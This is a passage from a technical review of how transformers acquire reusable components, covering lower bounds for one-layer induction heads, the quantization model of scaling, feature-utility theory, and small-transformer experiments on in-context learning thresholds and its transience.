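Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study the job that an induction head does, with the rule that only the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token counts. They measure the size of a one-layer transformer as $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the number of entries in the residual stream and $p$ the number of bits of precision. They prove that a one-layer transformer that solves the task on every sequence of length $n$ must have

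$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that its size has to grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant while $p$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. If the sequences lengthen from a thousand tokens to a million, the minimum for one layer goes up a thousandfold, but the precision that two layers need only about doubles.

The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would share a message, and Bob could not recover a bit where they differ.

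Alice and Bob now write a sequence together. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. Alice fills the even positions with her bits, and a second question mark ends the sequence. If her bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third, they get

$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The earlier question mark comes just before Alice's third bit, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs that bit, 0, at the end.

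With one layer, Alice can compute her share alone, because a head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens, and each term depends on only one token and its position. For each head, Alice sends Bob the weighted average of her terms ($m$ numbers) and their total weight (one number). Bob adds his terms and gets the answer. The message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor, and it can't be shorter than $k$ bits, where $k$ is about half of $n$. This doesn't work for a second layer, because the vector at a single position may already mix Alice's tokens with Bob's.

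The proof holds for any functions that encode the input and decode the output, so a bigger MLP layer after the heads would not help. But the bound applies only to models that answer correctly on every possible sequence, and it is loose at realistic sizes. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and a 768-entry residual stream, so at 16 bits $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single layer of that width solving the task, and can't by itself explain why Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. Sanford and colleagues mention that Bietti and colleagues (2023) had trouble training one-layer transformers on the task, but that difficulty may be due as much to training as to what one layer can represent.

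Similar bounds exist for other tasks. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer whose size grows more slowly than its input can't recognise correctly nested brackets either. For chains of $k$ lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup, an earlier paper by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky gives lower bounds for transformers with about $\log k$ layers, but these rest on an unproved conjecture about parallel computation.

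### What two layers can do

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, are enough for the basic induction head. A harder version predicts from what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, instead of only the last one. Earlier constructions used either $k$ heads in the first layer or a third layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each are enough for every $k$ if there is an MLP between them.

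The first head averages the codes of the previous $k$ tokens with weights proportional to powers of three. For $k=2$, the weights are 0.75 for the older token and 0.25 for the newer one, so "A B" gives $0.75A + 0.25B$ and "B A" gives $0.75B + 0.25A$. The average therefore preserves token order. The MLP drops the oldest token from this code and adds the current one, which gives a code for the $k$ tokens ending at the current position. The second head attends to positions whose preceding tokens have the same code.

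For a vocabulary of $S$ tokens and sequences of length $T$, the construction has a stream of $6S+3$ entries and

$$9(6S+3)^2 + (S+T)(6S+3)$$

parameters. With 10 tokens and a length of 100, that is 42,651. The number $k$ does not appear, although the precision of each parameter has to grow with it. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the stream would need about 300,000 entries, far more than any current model has. So the construction shows that two layers are enough in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of the smallest model that would do. Claims that a task "needs" a certain number of heads or layers also deserve some suspicion when they rest on constructions, because the next paper may find a smaller one.

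Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head only for $k=1$, in a simplified model. In the proof, training adjusts the first head's preference for each distance and the sharpness of the second head's attention, while everything else is already close to optimal.

All practical language models have more than two layers, so depth can't explain why a component would form at a billion parameters but not at a hundred million. The difference has to come from how a model divides its capacity.

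### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, or an algorithm such as continuing a numbered list. A well-trained network first learns the quanta that help with the most predictions, and a larger network goes on to learn less useful ones.

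The proposal explains how the total loss can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose the $k$-th skill on the list helps with a share of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

and that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total share of the skills still missing:

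$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters holds about $N/C$ skills, so its avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is the power law that researchers observe.

Each skill thus has its own critical network size, roughly $kC$ parameters for the $k$-th skill. With $\alpha=1$ and $C=1{,}000$, the hundredth skill needs a network of about 100,000 parameters. It comes up 10,000 times less often than the most common skill, so learning it would barely change the total loss.

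Michaud and colleagues also derive a data threshold. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, then from a dataset of $D$ examples it learns the skills whose frequency $p_k$ satisfies $Dp_k \ge \tau$. The number of skills learned then grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Learning ten times as many skills takes more than ten times as much data, because each new skill is rarer than the last.

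Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks with a single hidden layer and 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit input is odd or even. The rarest subtask came up about 6,000 times less often than the most common one. The total loss followed a power law as the hidden layer grew from 10 to 500 neurons, while each subtask went from unsolved to solved around a particular width. The order in which subtasks were solved as width increased was noisy, and they suspect that the random initial weights partly determined which subtasks a network learned.

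The evidence from language models is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a single model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This could happen if most predictions draw on several quanta, or if there are no quanta at all. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also reports an attempt to count quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 correctly predicted tokens according to which weights their gradients would change. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The Pythia loss curve implies −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

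Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of their proposal by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, but it suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud and colleagues' model predicts well how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

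The more serious problem for reusable components is that the derivation assumes each prediction uses at most one skill and no skill builds on another. An induction head breaks the second assumption because it depends on a previous-token head. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of dependent skills might be more realistic.

### The utility of a feature

The quantization model assumes that a network fills its capacity with the most useful components first. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives this order in a simple network and proposes how training produces it.

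They start from the usual formula for the loss of a language model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

With infinite data the last term vanishes, but a small model still has the loss $A/N^{a}$. A large enough model gets below that level with finite data. For the exponents that Huang and colleagues use, 0.46 and 0.51, and the most efficient split of computation between parameters and data, the larger model needs about four times as many parameters. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the formula holds for infinite data, so the argument is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show which parts of the data the small model fails to learn.

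To find out, they analyse a network that has to solve many linear regression tasks. Each task's answer depends on certain features, which here are directions in the input. An encoder compresses the input to $N$ numbers that all tasks share, and each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from them. $N$ is the network's width. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of training examples that come from task $k$, and let $\lambda_{k,j}$ be the strength of its $j$-th feature, meaning how much of the answer depends on it. If the encoder drops that feature, the average loss rises by

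$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The best encoder of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network of width 4 therefore learns four features of the common task, the last of them minor, and none of the rare task's. It could represent the rare task's main features if it had nothing else to learn. This limit is different from the one in Sanford and colleagues' proof, where the network can't represent the solution at all.

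In general, let $\mu_N$ be the utility of the $N$-th best feature among the common tasks. A rare feature survives once the network is wide enough that its own utility is at least as high:

$$N^{\text{crit}} = \min\{N : \mu_N \le \pi_r\lambda_r\}.$$

If the common tasks' utilities fall as $1/N^2$, a rare feature with a utility of 0.0025 needs a width of 20, because $1/20^2 = 0.0025$. A feature with a utility of 0.0001, which is 25 times lower, needs a width of 100, which is only five times larger. By the same formula, making the rare task four times as frequent halves the width it needs, so changing the data can substitute for a larger network. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' results on invented biographies.

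### Why training does not keep the rare feature

The ranking describes the best possible encoder. Huang and colleagues also want to explain why a small network forgets what it has just learned from a rare example.

Take a network that has learned the $N$ best common features, and rotate the weakest of them by a small angle $\theta$ towards the rare feature. The average loss changes by

$$(\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\,\sin^2\theta.$$

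In the $1/N^2$ example, a width of 10 gives $\mu_N = 0.01$. For a rare feature with a utility of 0.0025, the bracket is 0.0075, so any movement towards the feature raises the average loss, and later training on common tasks reverses the movement. At a width of 50, $\mu_N$ is 0.0004 and the bracket is −0.0021. Moving towards the feature now lowers the loss, and training continues in that direction.

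Huang and colleagues call this effect gradient interference, because the updates for common tasks overwrite the update for the rare one. For a single neuron shared by two tasks, they calculate that $G$ steps on the common task multiply the progress made on a rare example by about $e^{-2\eta G}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a gap of 1,000 steps, about 14% of that progress is left when the next rare example arrives.

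They also prove that the common tasks' gradient has a norm of at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1\delta}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among the common tasks and $\delta$ is the loss on those tasks that the encoder has yet to remove. A wide network can make $\delta$ small, which limits how much the common tasks change its weights. But in this linear model, the gradient is exactly zero once the encoder has settled on the $N$ best features for the common tasks, even if $N$ is small. The formula with $\sin^2\theta$ explains more of the forgetting, because it describes what happens after a rare example has moved the encoder away from that point.

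### Tests with artificial tasks

Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 regression tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task closely matched the prediction from utilities, and rare tasks improved only in the wider networks. In the simplest version, where every task has a single feature, the $k$-th most frequent task should need a width of exactly $k$, and the results matched this as closely as the 17 widths they tried could show.

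The main runs took 100,000 steps. To check whether narrow networks were just slow to learn, Huang and colleagues continued training to a million steps at six widths from 8 to 256. On the tasks a network had failed to learn, its loss stayed near that of always guessing the average. In other runs, they made the rare tasks more complex, so that some needed 12 features and others two. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

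Another experiment isolated the effect of forgetting by withholding the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks kept enough to build on. The ranking by utility depends only on overall frequency, so it predicts that the gap between batches has no effect. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that forgetting has its own effect.

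### Tests in language models

These networks are linear and the experimenters know every feature, so the result might not carry over to language models. Huang and colleagues therefore trained OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, at nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Training used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with a few artificial examples mixed in. The models grew mostly in width, and the smallest had 8 layers while the others had 16.

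For the artificial tasks, Huang and colleagues picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and assigned each a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict a label for whether the first has the lower number. In the addition task, it must predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, modulo 100. They kept half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for testing, and varied how often task examples appeared in training, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

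Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, both on pairs in the training data and on unseen pairs. Only the larger models solved unseen addition problems, and only when examples were more frequent. The effect of size is clearest in the comparison task. When an example appeared at least once every 400,000 tokens or so, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text, and size only made learning more efficient. With only one example per batch of about 4 million tokens, the smaller models departed from this relationship one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. The task therefore had a visible critical size only at the lower frequency.

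In a model that had learned the comparison, Huang and colleagues also found a component, a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that carries a token's place in the secret order. When they swapped its value between two inputs, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time. This direction formed sooner in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

There is some evidence that forgetting also plays a role. Huang and colleagues found that loss on the comparison task was higher when they supplied 100 examples every 100 batches than when they supplied one in every batch. For the neurons most involved in the task, all in the first MLP layer, they then compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text often happened to push these neurons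 in the direction that improved the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero, at 0.00008 ± 0.02.

This is good evidence that frequency and size interact, but the mechanism is less thoroughly tested. The gradient measurements cover a few neurons in one layer and show only that interference is lower in models that learn the task. All the models also used the same initial learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The results don't test the formula for critical width either, because nobody knows the utilities of the features of ordinary text that compete for space in a network. Huang and colleagues present their theory as one part of the explanation, alongside limits on what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

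### Why tasks would share a component

The theory explains which features a network keeps, but it explains little about reuse. Huang and colleagues assume that different tasks depend on entirely separate features, and each task has its own decoder. For the language models, they deliberately chose tasks unlike anything in normal text. In both cases, a feature had little chance to be useful for more than one task.

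The mathematics can be extended to features that several tasks share, because the tasks' utilities for a shared feature add up in the loss. If 25 tasks each use a separate feature with a utility of 0.0001, each feature needs a network width of at least 100 in the $1/N^2$ example. If all 25 use the same feature, its utility is 0.0025 and a width of 20 is enough. On this argument, widely reused components should form in fairly small networks and larger networks should mostly add specialised ones, which is roughly the opposite of the idea that reuse appears only at large sizes.

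But this extension covers only features that tasks already have in common. Comparing two prices and comparing two dates involve different tokens. A single component can do both only if the network first converts prices and dates to a common form, which takes extra capacity. A larger network may have more room for this conversion, or it may have enough room to learn two separate comparisons. A linear model with a single encoder can't predict which will happen.

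Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, offer a reason why dividing a task into parts would pay off at all, which is that it saves data. They consider tasks whose answer is a sum of several functions, each of which depends on only a few combinations of the inputs:

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^{\top}x).$$

Here $U_j$ picks out the combinations that the $j$-th function needs. With ten inputs that each have ten possible values, a network that treats the answer as an arbitrary function of all ten must handle 10 billion combinations. If the answer is a sum of five functions of two inputs each, the network has only 500 values to learn.

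In one theoretical analysis, the number of training examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, but the number does not depend on that dimension if the network is divided into modules that match the task. Experiments with ordinary networks on sums of sine waves, with 5 to 9 input dimensions, broadly agreed with the predicted exponential growth.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the network is a linear function of its parameters, the designer divides it into modules in advance, and the task has the same additive structure. Even with modules built in, ordinary training failed to make good use of them in experiments that Boopathy and colleagues cite, so they developed a separate learning rule to match modules to the parts of the task. So even though a modular solution would need less data, a transformer with no built-in modules may not find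 one.

Each of their modules also contributes only once to a single answer, so the modules divide the labour but are not reused. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization and Training Efficiency?* (Patil et al., 2025) did test reuse, by comparing ordinary networks with networks designed so that several parts of the task share a module. Sharing made learning more efficient and improved generalisation, especially when data was scarce. If sharing is worthwhile because data is scarce, more examples of the same tasks could weaken the pressure towards it, while more tasks with few examples each could strengthen it.

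## Controlled experiments on small transformers

Ordinary text does not come divided into tasks, so nobody can count the tasks that a language model has learned from. Researchers therefore invent tasks and train small transformers on them from scratch, which lets them vary the number of tasks separately from model size. These experiments can show whether more tasks lead a network to learn one general procedure, and whether that procedure requires a network of a certain size.

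### Learning to label scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks out of MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random permutation $\rho$ of the ten labels, and turned every image $x$ with label $y$ into

$$(Ax,\; \rho(y)).$$

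The matrix mixes all the pixels of an image, so the result looks like noise. Because it mixes them in the same way throughout a task, two images of a 3 still tend to resemble each other more than a 3 resembles an 8. The permutation might label every 3 as a 7 in one task and as a 0 in another.

The transformer reads 100 images from one task and predicts the label of each in turn, receiving the correct label only with the next image. A model that doesn't know the task has to guess the first label, but by the hundredth image it has 99 labeled examples in its context.

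For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network that sees one image at a time and so can only memorise. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. The transformers could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, and also did well on scramblings that had never occurred in training, but only when the model was large enough and there were at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ training tasks.

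To tell memorising from learning, the experimenters compared accuracy on the last image of a sequence with accuracy on the first. They found three phases as the number of tasks grew:

1. With few tasks, the model memorises them all. It is right from the first image, so further examples bring no gain.
2. With more tasks, it improves over the sequence, but only on tasks from training. It uses the examples to recognise which known task it is facing.
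3. With many tasks, it also improves on new ones, including tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

After training only on scrambled digits, the transformer labelled the hundredth image correctly 73.7% of the time in new digit tasks and 62.2% of the time in clothing tasks. Gradient descent, with one update per example on the same 99 examples, reached 70.3% and 50.8%. On colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the transformer reached only 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing, so its procedure works across different kinds of images but is not powerful.

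One learned procedure clearly serves thousands of tasks here, so it is a subroutine in this report's sense. Kirsch and colleagues did not look for the heads or neurons that carry it out, so we don't know whether it is also a component.

### Memory, parameters and the loss plateau

The "large enough model" in this result may be a matter of memory more than of parameters. Whatever a model learns from the prompt, it has to hold somewhere until it makes its prediction. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, holds it in one vector of fixed length. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token in every layer, so its memory grows as

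$$N_K \times N_L \times N_T,$$

where $N_K$ is the size of a key, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the length of the sequence. With keys of 32 numbers, 4 layers and 100 tokens, the product is 12,800. An LSTM with a hidden vector of 256 numbers has about a fiftieth of that, and the one that Kirsch and colleagues trained got only 25.4% on new digit tasks. (They also found larger LSTMs hard to train, so memory may not be the whole reason.)

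In a comparison of several architectures over a range of sizes, memory predicted how well a model learned from examples better than parameter count did. Models with equal memory learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed widely. Within a family of transformers, memory and parameter count usually grow together, because extra layers add to both. An apparent critical number of parameters could therefore be a critical amount of memory. A longer prompt also adds memory, with hardly any new parameters.

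Training time further complicates the search for a critical size. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau the model picked up small biases in the training tasks and got slightly worse on new ones. Larger batches (here, more tasks per weight update) shortened the plateau, roughly as a power law, and more training tasks lengthened it. After 50,000 steps, some runs had memorised, some had learned the general procedure and others were still on the plateau.

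A training run that stops on the plateau looks the same as one whose model is too small. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau without changing the model by using one fixed label permutation for part of every batch. This gave the network something easy to memorise first, and it then learned the general procedure. It is unclear why this helps, but the result means that failing to learn within a fixed number of steps is poor evidence that a network lacks capacity.

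### When a larger model needs more tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, for which the best possible answer is known. Each task is a list $w$ of eight numbers, and each example pairs a random input $x$ with a target $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$. The model sees up to 16 examples and must predict the next target. The training data come from a fixed set of $M$ of these lists.

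There are two ideal strategies. A model that has memorised all $M$ tasks can check how well each fits the examples so far and average them with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most runs. If one task has a total squared error of 0.5 and another of 2.0, the first gets $e^{3}\approx 20$ times the weight of the second. No strategy has a lower training loss than this one, but on a new task it can only blend the lists it knows. The alternative is ridge regression, which computes

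$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

from the examples $X$ and $y$ in the prompt. It ignores the training tasks and is the best strategy for new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences per task. Below a certain number of tasks, this extra training made the model's predictions less like ridge regression. Above that number, it made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

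For a transformer with 8 layers and a residual stream of 128 entries, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. For one with 4 layers and 64 entries, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096. So with 8,192 tasks, more training pushes the small model towards the general procedure and the large one towards memorising. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the large one had no effect, so the relationship between model size and the threshold seems to level off.

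This result is compatible with what Kirsch and colleagues found, although it looks like the reverse. A network has to be big enough to carry out the general procedure, and even the small regression models were. Beyond that size, extra capacity mainly makes memorising easier, so it takes more tasks to make memorising a bad option. For a given number of tasks, models may therefore learn the general procedure only if they are neither too small nor too large. The effect of weight decay, which constrains memorising by penalising large weights, supports this reading. It lowered the threshold, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

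The threshold grew surprisingly slowly with the difficulty of the problem. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list. When Raventós and colleagues trained the small model four times as long, its threshold did not change.

### Two mechanisms and two thresholds

Neither of these studies examined what changed inside the network at the threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did so for a simpler task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. Each chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities for the next state given the current one, and the model has to predict the next state from the sequence so far.

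A model can base its prediction on how often each state occurs or on which pairs of neighbouring states occur. In either case, it can compute the prediction from the sequence alone, or use the sequence to identify one of the $K$ chains and recall that chain's table. Gibson and colleagues found all four of these strategies, at different stages of training and different values of $K$. They traced a circuit for each by mean-ablating one connection at a time.

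The best general strategy uses a statistical version of the induction head. This head attends to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states at those positions. If B has followed A three times and C has followed A once, the prediction after A is 75% B and 25% C.

The best memorising strategy uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last MLP layer combines the average with the current state to produce the prediction:

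$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a compact code for the chain. When the experimenters replaced it with the average from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the other chain's table. The code resembles the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found in language models, but here the MLP layers are essential for both producing and using it.

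The statistical induction head forms abruptly, and Gibson and colleagues explain why it forms at all. Let $\delta$ be how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ how strongly the second layer matches the current state against what the first layer wrote. Each is useless for the final strategy without the other, so one would expect the gain to be proportional to $\beta\delta$, which gives training no direction to move in when both are zero. But in a simplified transformer with eight main parameters, they derived a loss of

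$$L \approx L_0 - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta.$$

The two small coefficients come from incidental statistics of the data, such as a slight tendency for a chain to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. They push both parameters upwards until the circuit starts to work, and then the loss drops suddenly. This effect weakens as sequences get longer, so the circuit takes longer to form. The number of chains does not affect how long it takes.

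Memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows, which leads to the first threshold, at about 94 chains. Below it, the network starts to memorise before an induction head can form. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and therefore receives larger updates, which hinders the other circuit's learning. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the last MLP layer the identity of the current chain, raised it about tenfold. A fixed limit on what the network can represent could not have produced the first shift, because that intervention left the architecture unchanged.

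Between the first threshold and the second, the induction head forms first but memorisation eventually replaces it. The time this takes grows roughly as

$$(K_2^* - K)^{-2},$$

and fitting this curve puts the second threshold $K_2^*$ at about 7,000 chains. By the same formula, going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 makes the general strategy last four times as long. Above the threshold it should last indefinitely. The figure is an extrapolation, since runs close to the threshold would take too long, but a separate estimate from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000.

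Gibson and colleagues link the second threshold to capacity because a memorising network has to store every table and retrieve the right one. They tested this with a minimal model containing only the operations of the task recognition head, and varied its parts. The number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew about exponentially with the size of $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ had fewer than 100 entries. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the code cut that number by a factor of ten, while changing the MLP that writes it made little difference. This is good evidence about the minimal model, but they did not vary the size of the full transformer in the same way, so the link to its threshold of 7,000 remains a hypothesis.

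The minimal model has no induction head, but with very many chains it still learned the general strategy, provided $\varphi$ had at least about 100 entries, enough to hold a whole ten-by-ten table. A task recognition head therefore needs a fairly wide network to carry out the general strategy, wider than an induction head needs.

| Experiment | Network | Tasks | Number of tasks at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
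| Kirsch and colleagues | 4 layers, various widths | Scrambled digits | At least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues | 4 layers, width 64 | Regression | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues | 8 layers, width 128 | Regression | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Gibson and colleagues, first threshold | 2 layers, width 64 | Markov chains | About 94 |
| Gibson and colleagues, second threshold | 2 layers, width 64 | Markov chains | About 7,000 (extrapolated) |

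The numbers in the last column measure different things. The regression threshold concerns which direction more training moves a model, so it is most like the second threshold for Markov chains. The first Markov chain threshold depends on how fast the model learns, and anything that changes that speed can move it.

### Recombining known operations

In all these experiments, the tasks differ in content but have the same form. A network with a stock of reusable parts should also be able to combine them in new ways. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) argues that in-context learning in language models is this kind of recombination.

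Their theory concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity, trained on documents that a grammar builds from a stock of operations. One operation might name a country's capital, and another might repeat something for a list of objects. Take a prompt that lists countries with their capitals. The simplest process that could have produced it is a loop around "name the capital", even if no training document contained that list, so the predictor continues the pattern. Hahn and Goyal prove that the expected total number of errors over a prompt with $n$ examples is at most of the order of

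$$R_n + D[\tau_\phi],$$

where $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the number of steps needed to describe the task in the grammar and $R_n$ is the extra cost of describing the repetition. A task that takes more steps to describe may thus need more examples, but if repetition is cheap to describe, the error rate goes to zero as the prompt gets longer.

The experiments tested the idea on transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters, in an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions that map objects to objects. Short random programs with loops, conditions and variables generated the documents in one training set. Three other training sets contained the same functions with less structure, and one of these contained only prompts that listed inputs and outputs of a single function.

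At 85 million parameters, the model trained on those prompts could only evaluate a function from examples. The model trained on the programs' output was nearly perfect at this and could handle several tasks that combined functions, though it was only somewhat better than chance at yes-or-no classification. Models can evidently learn the task without training examples that look like the test, and training only on such examples produces a narrow skill.

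Hahn and Goyal also kept two of the functions from appearing in the same program during training, and report that the models could still combine them when a prompt required it. This is more direct evidence of reuse than success on another scrambled digit task, because the model must have learned each function in a form that works with one it never appeared with in training. They also report that in-context learning emerged as they increased parameters and data. But their larger models had more layers, more heads and a wider residual stream, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. Their theory doesn't predict a minimum model size, because it assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited capacity.

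Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) give a similar account in *Schema-learning and Rebinding as Mechanisms of In-context Learning and Emergence*, using a different kind of sequence model whose internal states are easy to interpret. The model learns templates with open slots, picks one that suits the prompt and fills its slots with new tokens. Different abilities appeared at different levels of spare capacity, which they take as a sign that more complex templates need more spare capacity. This shows that reusable templates can be sufficient for in-context learning, but because the model is not a transformer, it does not show that language models have them.

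### In-context learning that fades

A component that forms during training may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Every training prompt contained labelled examples of the right class, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it. To see which it did, they tested it on prompts where they had assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorized labels were no help.

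Accuracy on these prompts rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so the ability appeared stable. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Making it wider gave a higher peak and a slower decline. When the training data permitted only one of the two strategies, width consistently helped with remembering labels but not with learning from the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that a wider residual stream probably helps by giving the two strategies more room to coexist. If so, size affects how long in-context learning lasts more than whether it forms.

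In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and found that the model reuses part of its earlier circuit. At first, the two layers form an induction circuit, which copies the label of the matching example. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous token. The second-layer heads still copy a label from the prompt, but they now select the label that the model has memorized for that class.

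To check that the second layer had stayed the same, the experimenters inserted the final weights of that layer and the output layer into saved copies of the network from earlier in training. This barely changed the copies' behaviour, except for those from the very beginning of training. The same second-layer weights thus support both strategies. They also help the network learn the first strategy, in-context learning. On data that required it, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but a network that started with the finished second layer learned quickly.

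This is the clearest case in these experiments of a component that researchers both located and showed to be reusable. But the component serves two ways of solving the same task, so it provides little evidence about reuse across tasks. It also shows how much a head's role depends on its inputs, since the second-layer heads work as induction heads only while the first layer supplies information about previous tokens.

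Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model. Four vectors stand for parts of the network, with $b$ and $c$ shared by both strategies, $a$ needed only for in-context learning and $d$ only for the remembered labels. The loss is

$$\big(L_1(a,b,c)+\mu\big)\,L_2(d,b,c) + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2,$$

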